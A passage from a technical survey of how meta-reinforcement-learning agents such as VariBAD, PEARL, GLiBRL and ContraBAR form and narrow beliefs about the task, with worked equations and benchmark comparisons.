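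Every time step has its own bound because the agent needs a usable belief throughout the trial. A 60-step trial on the grid has 61 beliefs, counting the initial one, and each is used to predict all 60 rewards, for a total of 3,660 predictions. For longer trials, Zintgraf and colleagues train on a random subset. Each sample has the form $\mu_t + \sigma_t\varepsilon$, so the gradient of the prediction error passes through it to the means and variances, and then to the encoder's weights.

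### Why the decoder also predicts the future

VariBAD adapts the variational autoencoder, a model that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Reconstructing only the past, the direct equivalent here, does almost nothing to train the belief on the grid. Until the agent finds the goal, every past reward is −0.1, so a decoder that predicts "no reward" for every cell reconstructs the past perfectly. The loss never penalises it for making that prediction for the unvisited cells, even though one of them contains the goal. When Zintgraf and colleagues trained a decoder on the past alone, it predicted "no reward" for unvisited cells too, and the agent's return was lower.

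The complete trial is available during training, so the belief at step 12 can also be tested on steps 13 to 60, when the agent may reach cells it had not yet visited. If ten candidate cells remain and the decoder has to predict the reward at one of them picked at random, its best prediction is a probability of 0.1, because the goal is there in a tenth of the trials with that history. As in RL-squared, the model learns the posterior from frequencies in the training data.

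Predicting only the future also produced good returns, but the belief then gave some visited cells a substantial probability of containing the goal. The agent seldom revisits an empty cell, so these errors barely affect returns. Predicting only the next step left out too much, and returns were lower. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore made the decoder predict the whole trial, the only choice that produced accurate beliefs about both visited and unvisited cells.

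### The previous belief as the prior

The derivation leaves open which prior to put into the KL term. An obvious choice is the standard normal distribution at every step, but VariBAD uses the previous belief, $q_{t-1}$. For one component of $z$, if the previous belief has mean $m$ and variance $v$ and the new one has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{v}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - m)^2}{v} - 1\right].$$

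Take a move from mean 0 and variance 1 to mean 1 and variance 0.25:

$$\frac{1}{2}\big[\ln 4 + 0.25 + 1 - 1\big] \approx 0.82 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The shift of the mean contributes 0.5 of the 0.82 nats, and the narrowing contributes 0.32.

Suppose the agent makes this move at the first step of a 60-step trial and learns nothing further. With a fixed prior, the penalty is 0.82 nats at every step, or about 49 in total for this component, and the encoder can reduce that total by letting the belief drift back towards the prior. If the prior is the previous belief, the penalty is 0.82 nats at the first step and zero for as long as the belief doesn't change. Reversing the move would add 2.81 nats, more than three times the original penalty. The penalty therefore favours keeping a concentrated belief, which makes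 sense when the task stays the same throughout the trial and the belief is right.

Zintgraf and colleagues compare this with Bayesian filtering, in which each posterior becomes the prior for the next observation. The resemblance is loose, because a Bayesian filter multiplies the old posterior by the likelihood of only the newest observation, while VariBAD tests each new belief on the entire trial. They compared four versions on the grid, on a task where a simulated four-legged robot must reach an unknown goal, and on a navigation task where a point must find a goal on a semicircle.

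| Prior in the KL term | Latent variance on the grid | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Previous belief | falls during the search, collapses when the agent finds the goal | good in all three |
| Previous belief, but with no gradient passing through it | inflexible latent space | much lower in all three |
| Standard normal at every step | rises sharply after the agent finds the goal | good, except on the semicircle |
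| No KL term | close to zero throughout | slightly lower |

The rise in the third row is the drift back towards the prior, which happens just when the agent should be most certain. The second row shows that details matter. In VariBAD's default version, the gradient of the KL term adjusts the earlier belief as well as the later one, so the earlier belief is also trained to be a good starting point for what comes next. *VariBASed*, a 2026 method that adds planning, still uses a belief from some steps earlier as its prior.

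### Keeping the policy's gradient out of the encoder

The full training objective adds the bounds to the expected return $J$, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ J(\psi, \phi) + \lambda \sum_t \mathrm{ELBO}_t(\phi, \theta) \Big].$$

The encoder's weights $\phi$ appear in both parts, so both could shape the belief. But Zintgraf and colleagues treat the means and variances as fixed inputs when they train the policy, so only the ELBO changes the encoder.

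*VariBAD* keeps the return's gradient out of the encoder largely for speed. It trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which reuses each batch of experience for several updates. If these updates also changed the encoder, every belief in the batch would need recomputing each time, and training would take about 66 per cent longer. Blocking the gradient also removes the need to choose the weighting $\lambda$ and stops the two gradients from interfering with each other. In tests on two four-legged locomotion problems, letting the return's gradient through helped slightly in one and seriously harmed performance in the other when the weighting was poorly chosen. *VariBASed* also blocks the gradients of its policy and value estimates at the belief.

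Separate training also lets the encoder learn from a large store of old trials, while PPO uses only recent ones. The drawback is that the encoder learns what predicts rewards, which may not be what matters for earning them. A small difference between two tasks may add little to the prediction error but still require quite different actions.

### What makes the variance fall, and what can stop it

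The decoder receives a sample of $z$, not the mean, so variance in the belief makes its predictions less precise. While many goals are still possible, even the best predictions are uncertain, so a slightly different $z$ makes them only a little worse. Once the agent has found the goal, the best predictions are definite, and a sample closer to the code for another cell makes them much worse. The variance falls when narrowing the belief improves prediction by more than it increases the KL penalty.

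A simple approximation shows how the two balance. Suppose that near the mean, variance adds $\frac{1}{2}k\sigma^2$ to the prediction loss, where $k$ measures how quickly the predictions get worse as $z$ moves. Let $v$ be the previous variance and $\beta$ the weight on the KL term. With the decoder and the previous belief held fixed, the best new variance satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{v} + \frac{k}{\beta}.$$

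With $\beta = 1$, this has the same form as Bayes' rule for a Gaussian quantity measured with Gaussian noise, where every measurement adds to the inverse variance. If $v = 1$ and $k = 3$, the variance falls to 0.25, as in the example above. But Zintgraf and colleagues didn't always use a weight of 1. They used 0.1 for one of the locomotion problems and 0.01 for the grid, and with these weights the same $k$ would bring the variance down to about 0.03 and 0.003. On the grid, where the decoder's outputs are probabilities, a weight of 0.01 amounts to counting each prediction a hundred times. This is sharpening without new evidence. (With squared error it is harder to say what the right weight would be, since it also stands in for the unknown noise in the rewards.)

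The formula also shows that $k$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to $z$, not how much evidence the agent has, although the two usually rise together.

This matters most when the posterior has several separate peaks. Suppose a clue leaves only two equally likely tasks, with codes at −2 and +2 on one latent dimension and a variance of 0.25 around each. A single Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance is centred at 0, where there is no task. Its variance is 4.25, making it far broader than the initial belief even though the clue has ruled out every other task. Alternatively, the Gaussian can fit just one peak, with a variance of 0.25, but it will then be centred on the wrong task half the time.

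VariBAD can represent uncertainty with little latent variance, because it learns its codes, and a code need not stand for one task. For example, the goal may be in one of four cells, with no evidence yet about which. If every $z$ stands for a single goal, and the decoder gives that cell a probability of 0.99 and each of the others 0.01, a randomly drawn $z$ produces an average loss of 6.9 nats, summed over the four cells. A code that the decoder translates into 0.25 for each cell produces a loss of only 2.2 nats. Training therefore favours codes that represent a state of knowledge, such as "could be any of the four", and a belief can concentrate on such a code with hardly any variance. The experiment without a KL term fits this account, because the variance vanished completely but returns dropped only slightly. The means must therefore have carried most of the information about uncertainty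 that the policy needed. Low latent variance is thus weak evidence that the agent is sure of its task, and the decoder's predictions from the belief are a better guide.

It is less clear how well learned codes make up for the limits of the Gaussian shape when tasks differ in kind. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* (2023) calls a single Gaussian insufficient for complex task distributions and uses a mixture of several. You and Kurniawati list two further problems with variational beliefs in general. In posterior collapse, the decoder learns to ignore $z$, so the belief can stay at the prior without penalty, whatever the agent observes. The amortisation gap arises because one encoder serves every history and may not output the best Gaussian for any particular one.

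### The grid

The grid used earlier to compare Bayes-optimal play with posterior sampling is small enough to check the learned belief against the exact one. Zintgraf and colleagues trained VariBAD with 20 random seeds to maximise its return over four 15-step episodes, then tested the agents for six episodes.

From the third episode on, VariBAD on average matched an agent that knows the goal. Bayes-optimal play reached that level one episode earlier, and posterior sampling three episodes later. Only 4 of the 20 VariBAD training runs found the exact Bayes-optimal policy. The others came very close, but the cells they left unsearched in the first episode did not all lie on one short path from the corner, so their second search took slightly longer. RL-squared also came close, though none of its 20 runs was exactly Bayes-optimal.

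The two methods differed more after the fourth episode, the last one covered in training. RL-squared's performance dropped, probably because its 128-number memory became unstable, while VariBAD's belief stayed the same. On the semicircle, Zintgraf and colleagues trained both agents for three episodes and ran them for 30. Both found the goal quickly, but RL-squared was again less stable afterwards. In these experiments, perhaps the clearest practical benefit of a concentrated belief is that an agent doesn't lose track of its task once it has identified it.

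In a typical trial, the decoder's predictions follow the exact posterior fairly closely. Before the first move, it predicts a possible reward at every candidate cell. It then rules out each cell as the agent visits it, and when the agent reaches the goal, only that cell remains. The probabilities for unvisited cells are somewhat too high. A likely reason is that the decoder is trained only on cells the agent visits, and the agent spends much of each trial sitting on the goal, so rewarded cells are overrepresented.

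The latent variance starts at 1, rises slightly during the search, and drops almost to zero once the agent finds the goal, while the means settle on fixed values. The final drop matches the exact posterior, but the earlier rise does not, because the exact posterior never becomes less certain in this task. Its entropy is 4 bits with 16 candidates left, 3 bits with 8 left, and zero when the agent has found the goal. Zintgraf and colleagues take the rise in variance as a sign that the standard normal may be a poor starting point, and suggest learning the initial belief as well.

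The size of the latent variable mattered little as long as it had more than two components. With only one or two, the belief could not hold enough information. Even 1,000 components reduced performance only slightly.

### The locomotion results

VariBAD became well known for its results in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to run. The 2019 experiments used four families of tasks: a two-legged "half-cheetah" running either forwards or backwards, a four-legged "ant" doing the same, the half-cheetah running at an unknown target speed, and a walker coping with randomly varied physics. The journal version added a humanoid and the ant with an unknown goal, and used ten seeds for each method instead of five.

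Only VariBAD and RL-squared adapted within the first episode. In the journal version, VariBAD got higher returns than RL-squared in every task family except the half-cheetah's target speeds, where the two did equally well. PEARL began to perform well only from the third episode. With the half-cheetah, it sometimes ran the wrong way for the first two episodes, as expected of an agent that commits to a sampled task for a whole episode. But Zintgraf and colleagues trained PEARL to do well after three to five episodes, rather than in the first. PEARL also needed far less experience in meta-training, which took about 24 hours on the half-cheetah's two directions, compared with 48 for VariBAD and 60 for RL-squared.

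VariBAD's belief changed within a few steps in the half-cheetah problem. Its variance fell, and its means took opposite signs for "left" and "right". This is less impressive than it may sound. The rewards are dense, so a few steps in either direction reveal the answer, and there are only two tasks to choose from. The same holds for the humanoid and for the ant's two directions. In these three families, the agent had also trained on both of the tasks it faced in the test, so the results show fast identification of familiar tasks and say nothing about unseen ones. (For out-of-range tasks, Zintgraf and colleagues themselves expect trouble.)

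In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, VariBAD succeeded every time at reaching and pushing, within the first episode. It succeeded at picking up and placing an object 29 per cent of the time on average, because only 6 of 20 training runs learned anything. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the other 14 explored too little during meta-training. An encoder can't learn to tell tasks apart by their rewards if the agent rarely receives any.

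Later work narrowed VariBAD's lead over plain recurrent agents. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, attributed much of these agents' weakness to implementation. With separate recurrent networks for the policy and the value estimate, and a more sample-efficient learning algorithm, their agent outperformed specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments. But Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, point out that on VariBAD's own four locomotion problems the recurrent agent won only one, drew another and clearly lost the other two, although it had received more tuning.

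They then compared methods, tuning all of them equally. Their agent has no explicit belief. Its recurrent memory feeds a hypernetwork, which outputs the weights of the policy network. On VariBAD's grid, this agent learned fastest and reached the highest return. Among the locomotion tasks, it matched the best of the other methods on the walker and target-speed ones. It beat them all, including VariBAD with a hypernetwork, on the tasks where the half-cheetah or the ant runs in one of two directions. Each method had only three seeds, so small differences mean little, but high returns on these benchmarks evidently don't require an explicit distribution. VariBAD's more lasting advantage is that a researcher can decode its belief and check it against the true task.

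## Other belief encoders and how each one narrows

VariBAD's belief narrows when its encoder outputs smaller variances, which the encoder can learn to do for reasons other than evidence. Some other agents also use a network to set the belief's width but train it differently, while others compute the width with a fixed formula. The choice matters mainly when observations repeat each other, contradict each other or carry no information about the task.

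### Learning from the right answers

Whoever designs the training tasks usually knows what distinguishes them, such as the position of the goal or the payoff of each arm. Humplik and colleagues use this knowledge as a label. Their agent has a separate recurrent network, the belief network, which takes in the trajectory so far and outputs a distribution $b_\theta(w \mid \tau)$ over task descriptions. Training minimises the log loss on the true description $w$:

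$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log b_\theta(w \mid \tau)\big].$$

The agent needs these labels only in training. On a new task it runs the belief network and never sees $w$.

As with RL-squared, the posterior enters through the frequencies in the training data. For any one history, the expected loss is

$$H\big(p(w \mid \tau)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(w \mid \tau) \,\|\, b_\theta(w \mid \tau)\big).$$

The network cannot affect the first term, and the second is zero only when the network's output equals the posterior. In the beacon example, two readings of "A" put the exact probability of A at 0.94. The expected loss is 0.41 bits for a network that outputs the exact posterior, 0.49 bits for one that puts 0.99 on A, and 0.68 bits for one that stays at 0.7. The loss therefore penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution. The design does not force the belief to narrow at every step, and the belief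 can widen after a contradictory reading, as the exact posterior does.

The KL term takes the two distributions in the reverse of the order used in variational training, so it heavily penalises a belief that gives little probability to a task that does occur. A single Gaussian fitted to two separate peaks will therefore spread over both, whereas variational training can let it settle on one.

The policy receives the activations of the belief network's last hidden layer instead of its output distribution. These activations hold more information than, for example, a distribution over a two-number goal position. Giving the policy samples from the belief worked worse in early trials. As in VariBAD, no gradient from the policy reaches the belief network.

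With these labels, the agent beat plain recurrent agents in all four of the harder control environments that Humplik and colleagues tried. In one of them, the agent controls a rolling ball and has to find an invisible target. At every second step, it receives a reward of 1 with probability $\min(0.5,\, 1/(1+d^2))$, where $d$ is the ball's distance from the target. That probability is 0.2 at distance 2 and 0.1 at distance 3, so a single reward gives little information about where the target is, and the agent has to build up its belief over many steps.

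In Numpad, their most difficult environment, a ball must roll over the tiles of a three-by-three grid in a hidden order, one of 704 possible. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each further part of the sequence, and has to remember events from more than 100 steps earlier. The probability that the belief gave to the true order jumped whenever the agent found the next tile. The belief also reflected the fact that every order runs through neighbouring tiles. Once an agent knew the first two tiles, its belief about the third concentrated on tiles next to them, before it had any direct evidence. But agents trained on about 630 of the orders still did worse on the rest.

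The Numpad experiments also compared labels, and the task description worked best. An expert's action or the index of the training task also helped, but log loss then gives the posterior over that label, and the label may leave out part of the task. If two tasks call for the same expert action, for example, that label does not train the network to tell them apart. An index has no value for an unseen task because it covers only the training tasks.

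The belief network also trains on trajectories from earlier policies, and it fitted them better than trajectories from the current policy. Humplik and colleagues reduced this gap with an information bottleneck, a noisy layer with a KL penalty that limits how much information passes through.

### PEARL: one Gaussian per transition

PEARL needs no task descriptions. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, start from the fact that the order of the transitions doesn't matter in a fully observed MDP. Their encoder processes each transition $c_n = (s_n, a_n, r_n, s'_n)$ separately, turns it into a Gaussian over the latent task variable, and multiplies the results:

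$$q(z \mid c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(z;\, \mu_n, \sigma_n^2\big).$$

For each component of $z$, the product is again a Gaussian, with

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

Precision is the inverse of variance, and the precisions of the factors add. Four factors of variance 1 therefore give a belief of variance 0.25, and a hundred give 0.01.

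Bayes' rule also has one factor per transition, so multiplying the factors is valid. The problem is their Gaussian shape. Suppose an agent on the five-by-five grid stays on an empty cell for four steps. The first step rules out that cell. The other three have the same probability under every remaining task, so they leave the exact posterior unchanged. PEARL's encoder turns the four identical transitions into four identical factors, and the variance falls to a quarter of what one factor gives. The encoder could output a very large variance for an uninformative transition, but it processes each transition separately, so it gives a repeat visit the same factor as a first visit.

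The formula also cannot widen the belief. If one transition points to a task with code −2 and another to a task with code +2, each with variance 0.25, the product is a Gaussian centred at 0 with variance 0.125, which is narrower than either piece of evidence and centred on a code that neither supports.

Another objection is that PEARL has no separate factor for the prior, so the transitions' factors must share out the prior's precision among themselves. *Generalised Linear Models in Deep Bayesian RL with Learnable Basis Functions* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) points out that the right factor for a transition therefore depends on how many other transitions there are. If the prior has variance 1 and each transition should add 0.1 to the precision, the correct precision is 1.1 after one transition and 11 after a hundred. Each factor then needs a precision of 1.1 in the first case and 0.11 in the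 second. An encoder that has learned to output 1.1 will reach a precision of 110 after a hundred transitions, which is ten times too high. One that has learned 0.11 will have a variance of about 9 after a single transition, which is wider than the prior.

Training can soften these errors without removing them. The encoder learns from the critic, the network that estimates the return, through the loss

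$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid c) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big).$$

A narrow belief gives the critic a more definite $z$, while the KL term pulls the belief back towards the prior. The resulting width suits value estimation at the amounts of data used in training and need not match the posterior's.

PEARL explores by posterior sampling, so successive episodes become more alike as the belief narrows. Narrowing too far harms such an agent because the spread of the samples is its main source of exploration.

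The method became influential mainly because Rakelly and colleagues reported that it needed 20 to 100 times less experience in meta-training than its predecessors. The policy learns from all stored data, but the encoder trains only on recently collected transitions because the full store differed too much from what the agent encounters on a new task. Treating transitions as an unordered set also simplifies training, but as Humplik and colleagues note, it doesn't extend easily to partially observed tasks. In Numpad, for example, the meaning of stepping on a tile depends on which tiles came before it.

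### GLiBRL: exact regression on learned features

GLiBRL, which You and Kurniawati introduced in December 2025, restricts the model until exact Bayesian updating becomes possible. A neural network turns each transition into a short vector of features. All tasks share this network and differ only in the weights that turn features into predictions. For rewards, the model is

$$r = c^{\top} w + \text{noise}, \qquad c = \phi(s, a, s'),$$

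and a similar model predicts the next state. The weights $w$ play the part of the latent task variable. The network $\phi$ can be as nonlinear as necessary, but once its features are fixed, finding $w$ is ordinary Bayesian linear regression.

Let the prior over $w$ have mean $m$ and precision matrix $\Xi$. Stack the feature vectors of $N$ transitions as the rows of a matrix $C$ and their rewards in a vector $\mathbf{r}$. The update is

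$$\Xi' = \Xi + C^{\top} C, \qquad m' = \Xi'^{-1}\big(\Xi\, m + C^{\top} \mathbf{r}\big).$$

The prior enters exactly once, so the problem with PEARL's factors doesn't arise. Each transition with features $c$ adds $c\,c^{\top}$ to the precision, which narrows the belief only in the direction of $c$. If two independent weights each have variance 1 in units of the noise variance, a transition with features $(1, 1)$ reduces the variance of their sum from 2 to about 0.67 and leaves the variance of their difference at 2. PEARL and VariBAD cannot represent such a belief, because their Gaussians treat the components as independent.

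The rewards do not appear in the update of $\Xi$. The narrowing in that matrix depends only on which states and actions the agent has tried, and surprising outcomes have no effect on it. They act through a second quantity, the noise level, which GLiBRL estimates along with the weights:

$$\Omega' = \Omega + \mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + m^{\top}\Xi\, m - m'^{\top}\Xi'\, m', \qquad \nu' = \nu + N.$$

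This belief can widen after a surprise, because the estimated noise variance, roughly $\Omega'/\nu'$, multiplies the whole covariance of the weights. With the starting values that You and Kurniawati use for rewards ($\Xi = 1$, $m = 0$, $\Omega = 1$, $\nu = 2$), a single weight has a variance of about 0.5. After one transition with feature 1, the variance drops to about 0.17 if the reward is 0, as the belief predicts, but rises to 1.5 if the reward is 4.

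The regression still handles repeated transitions poorly. It treats every transition as a new measurement with its own noise, which is right when the reward is noisy. But in a deterministic simulator, an exact repeat increases the estimate's precision even though it contains no new information.

Because every distribution has a closed form, training can maximise the exact probability of the data in place of a lower bound. For the reward model, each task contributes, up to a constant,

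$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\log|\Xi'| + \nu' \log\big|\tfrac{1}{2}\Omega'\big|\Big].$$

The first term penalises features that make the belief narrow, and the second penalises poor predictions. Larger features narrow the belief faster, but training keeps them only if they improve the fit enough to offset the larger penalty.

You and Kurniawati give the policy only the means because that worked best in their experiments. They acknowledge that this discards the uncertainty information in the covariances. The width of the belief therefore affects behaviour indirectly. As precision accumulates, each new transition moves the mean less.

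### Does variational training leave tasks indistinct?

The case for GLiBRL rests partly on a criticism of the evidence lower bound. You and Kurniawati argue that noisy gradient estimates, the amortisation gap and posterior collapse can all make the beliefs for different tasks very similar. An indistinct latent variable does little harm in many uses of variational autoencoders, but here the policy uses the belief to choose each action, so the agent adapts little if its belief hardly changes.

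The evidence for collapse is the KL divergence between VariBAD's beliefs before and after each new transition. On the robot benchmark ML10, this divergence was close to zero, while GLiBRL's beliefs clearly changed. This is not conclusive, because VariBAD's training objective penalises exactly this divergence, and a belief that has correctly settled on a task also stops changing. A better test would be to decode the belief and check whether it predicts different rewards for different tasks. Still, collapse would explain VariBAD's low success rates on ML10.

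ML10 and ML45 are benchmarks built from Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, in which a state is a list of 39 numbers and an action is a list of four. ML10 has ten kinds of task for training and five others for testing, and ML45 has 45 for training and five others for testing. The test tasks include closing a door and pulling a lever in ML10, and locking and unlocking a door in ML45. They are out-of-range because training never includes tasks of these kinds, though they share objects and movements with the training tasks. They are much harder than reaching for a target in a new position. PEARL succeeded in less than 3 per cent of ML10 attempts after 100 million training steps, according to an earlier study that You and Kurniawati cite.

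They trained GLiBRL ten times, for 20 million steps on ML10 and 90 million on ML45, and tested it without a separate adaptation phase. On ML10, its success rate was up to 2.7 times VariBAD's. On ML45, VariBAD got worse as training went on. They suspect this is because more training tasks make distinct latent codes harder to learn. The table compares the best test success rates with those of SDVT, another variational method, and of TrMRL and ECET, two transformers without an explicit belief.

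| Method | ML10 | ML45 |
|---|---|---|
| GLiBRL | 25% | 45% |
| SDVT | 19% | 20% |
| ECET | 18% | 38% |
| TrMRL | 14% | 23% |

The ML45 figures for the two transformers come from 50 million steps, when GLiBRL had reached 44 per cent. The other methods' figures come from published results rather than reruns by You and Kurniawati. All the figures are maxima over training, which favours noisy methods.

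The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In ML45, GLiBRL succeeded almost every time at locking and unlocking a door, and these two tasks account for about 40 of the 45 percentage points. In ML10, no method in the main comparison ever placed an object on a shelf. A later version of the comparison ranks the methods on each test task throughout training. On ML45, GLiBRL has the best average rank, 2.32, ahead of 2.48 for MAML, which has no task belief and adapts by changing its weights. On ML10, MAML is ahead, with 2.25 to GLiBRL's 2.50. VariBAD is last on ML10 and joint last on ML45.

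GLiBRL's advantage over VariBAD therefore looks solid, but the results don't show that exact inference produces it, because a more accurate model of the task did not reliably make the agent more successful. Fixing the noise level in advance made predictions of the next state worse, but in the first version of the work it made no obvious difference to success rates. When You and Kurniawati reduced the latent variable for dynamics from 16 components to 8, success on ML10 rose to 29 per cent while prediction errors increased slightly.

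### Telling futures apart, and correcting the belief by sampling

ContraBAR, from Choshen and Tamar (2023), removes the decoder altogether. A recurrent encoder summarises the history as a vector, and training presents that vector with one observation that really followed and several decoys that did not. The network must assign the highest score to the real one, given the actions in between. The best possible score is, up to a constant that doesn't affect the choice,

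$$\log \frac{p(\text{future} \mid \text{history, actions})}{p(\text{future})}.$$

After one "A" from the beacon, the next reading is "A" with probability 0.52, about 2.1 times the base rate of 0.25. After two, it is 0.67, or 2.7 times the base rate. The encoder must distinguish these two histories to get the scores right, so its vector must carry information about how concentrated the posterior is. Choshen and Tamar prove that, under certain assumptions, the vector is a sufficient statistic for Bayes-optimal control.

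The method does not reconstruct whole observations, so it also works with images, where a decoder like VariBAD's requires a lot of computation. With ordinary state inputs, its returns are comparable to those of the best earlier methods. The drawback, shared with RL-squared, is that the vector has no variance to read off. The quality of the belief also depends on the decoys. If the network can reject them without knowing the task, for instance because they show a different part of the room, the loss does little to make the network encode the task.

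*VariBASed* keeps a variational encoder but doesn't fully trust it when planning. The planner draws candidate tasks, called particles, from the encoder's new belief $q_{t+1}$. It then weights each one to match an exact Bayesian update of the encoder's previous belief $q_t$:

$$\omega(w) \propto \frac{q_t(w)\; p(h_t \mid w)}{q_{t+1}(w)}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the latest action, reward and next state. Suppose two tasks were equally probable before the latest observation, which is equally likely under both, but the encoder now makes the first task twice as probable as the second. The first task then appears twice as often among the particles, but each of its particles gets half the weight, so the weights cancel the sharpening that no evidence supports. They correct only the latest step, because the formula assumes the encoder's previous belief is correct. They also depend on a learned likelihood,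 and they correct the planner's value estimates without changing the belief that the agent carries forward.

To choose an action, the planner simulates several possible futures in its learned model and updates the belief along each one. It repeatedly drops futures with low weights and duplicates those with high weights, and the policy then learns from the best actions it finds. In a small gridworld, going from 8 simulated futures of one step to 32 of four steps clearly improved performance. In a function-optimisation problem, where the agent searches for the best point of an unknown curve, a larger simulation budget slightly reduced performance. Even in the gridworld, it is unclear whether the method beats simpler ones, because the RL-squared baseline failed to learn at all, possibly because it was poorly tuned.

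### Explicit uncertainty for transformers

Transformers can adapt to a new task from a record of past transitions in their input, which leaves any belief implicit, as in RL-squared. Two methods from 2026 add an explicit belief. One of them, *Heuristic Transformer* (Dippel, Peng and Lisitsa, 2026), trains a variational autoencoder on stored transitions to produce a belief over rewards, then trains a transformer to predict the optimal action from the recorded transitions, this belief and the current state. The variational encoder narrows the belief, so VariBAD's weaknesses carry over. The belief also omits the dynamics, and the paper describes its use as heuristic, without claiming Bayes-optimal behaviour.

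In Darkroom, a grid with a hidden goal, the agent adapted faster than a similar transformer without the belief, and the gap was larger on a bigger grid. Dippel and colleagues also report gains in four MuJoCo locomotion problems, for example 3,565 against 3,099 for a simulated walker. These gains are weak evidence that the belief helps, since each problem is essentially one fixed task and the best version trained on a mixture of data from two algorithms. The method also needs the optimal actions for its training tasks, which may be hard to obtain.

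SPICE represents uncertainty about the values of actions and has no variable for the task. Berkes, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior*, train an ensemble of networks to estimate each action's expected return. The ensemble supplies a prior, which is updated by Bayes' rule with evidence from the new task. When the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, precisions add, as in PEARL. The agent adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimate and picks the action with the highest total, which encourages it to try actions whose values it doesn't yet know. Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong value, which makes the prior's variance too small and the error slow to correct. If the prior's variance equals the noise variance, one observation counts as much as the prior, but if it is a hundredth of the noise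 variance, it takes a hundred observations to match the prior's weight.

Berkes and colleagues prove that the method's regret is nevertheless optimal in bandits and finite-horizon MDPs, even after training on poor data. Another abstract of the work, on the *Portrait of Donna Vakalis* page of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, describes a bandit analysis in which regret grows logarithmically and an inaccurate prior increases it early on. A method can therefore perform badly at first and still have optimal regret over a long run, but adapting within a few episodes depends mostly on that early performance.

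### When the data cannot tell tasks apart

All these rules assume that an encoder can learn from the training data what distinguishes one task from another. Stored data may not allow this. Suppose a goal lies at either the left or the right end of a corridor, and the data for each task come from an agent that already knew where to go. The "left" data contain only rewarded trips to the left, and the "right" data only rewarded trips to the right. Together, they fit two tasks with one goal each and a single task in which both ends always give a reward equally well.

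*Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2021) calls this problem MDP ambiguity. More data from the same agents would not resolve it. The data can separate two tasks only if they include the same state and action in both, with different outcomes. Until then, a belief about whether the left end gives a reward in the "right" task should stay wide.

A learned belief is likely to do the opposite. Humplik and colleagues' result that the policy drops out of the posterior holds only if the agent that collected the data could not see the task. Here it could, and in the stored data the frequency of each task given a trajectory is proportional to

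$$p(w) \prod_t \pi_w(a_t \mid x_t)\; P(r_t, x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t, w),$$

where $\pi_w$ is the policy that collected the data for task $w$. Everyone who went left was in the "left" task, so a belief network with perfect labels learns to infer the task from the direction of travel. When a new agent heads left at random, the network becomes certain of "left" before any reward arrives, although the exact posterior is still at one half.

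The fixed formulas do little to prevent unjustified narrowing. PEARL's precision grows with every step down the corridor. GLiBRL's belief stays wide in untried directions, but the model can fit these data with a single feature that means "at either end", and a reward on the left then narrows its belief about the right as well.

Dorfman and colleagues' main remedy is reward relabelling. If the tasks differ only in their rewards and the reward functions are available, a trip to the left can be given the rewards it would have earned in the "right" task. The data for that task then include an unrewarded visit to the left end. Relabelling does not work when the dynamics differ, because the states would have been different too. In that case, they propose collecting data by running the policies from one task in the others.

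| Method | Form of the belief | Training signal | What narrows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humplik and colleagues' belief network | Distribution over task descriptions | Log loss on the true description | Labels become more predictable from the history | Needs labels for every training task |
| PEARL | Gaussian with independent components | Critic's error plus a KL penalty | Precisions of single transitions add | Counts repeats as evidence and cannot widen |
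| GLiBRL | Gaussian over regression weights, plus a noise level | Exact probability of the data | $C^{\top}C$ adds to the precision, scaled by the estimated noise | Counts exact repeats, and the policy sees only the means |
| ContraBAR | Vector without an explicit width | Picking the real future from decoys | Differences between histories that change the scores | Uncertainty is hard to read off |
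| VariBASeD | Variational belief with weighted particles | Lower bound, with planned actions as policy targets | Encoder output, with a one-step correction in planning | Earlier errors persist |
| Heuristic Transformer | Latent distribution over rewards | Variational training, then optimal actions | Encoder output | Omits dynamics and needs optimal actions |
| SPICE | Distribution over action values | Value estimates from an ensemble | Bayesian update of the values | A confident but wrong prior is slow to correct |

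## How closely learned beliefs match the true posterior

An encoder's belief can narrow for reasons other than evidence, so narrowing alone doesn't show that the belief is right. In small problems, researchers can compute the exact posterior and try to decode it from the agent's memory. They can also compare the agent's behaviour with that of a known Bayes-optimal agent. A third approach, which needs no exact solution, is to check for properties that every Bayesian agent must have, such as reaching the same belief whatever the order of independent observations. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another because they measure different things.

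### Decoding the posterior from the memory

In a decoding test, researchers record the agent's memory after each of many histories, compute the exact posterior for each one, and train a second model, called a probe, to predict the posterior from the memory. If the probe predicts accurately on new histories, the memory contains enough information to work out the posterior.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured that information directly. They used the mutual information between the memory $m$ and the exact belief $b$:

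$$I(m; b) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(m, b) \,\|\, p(m)\,p(b)\big).$$

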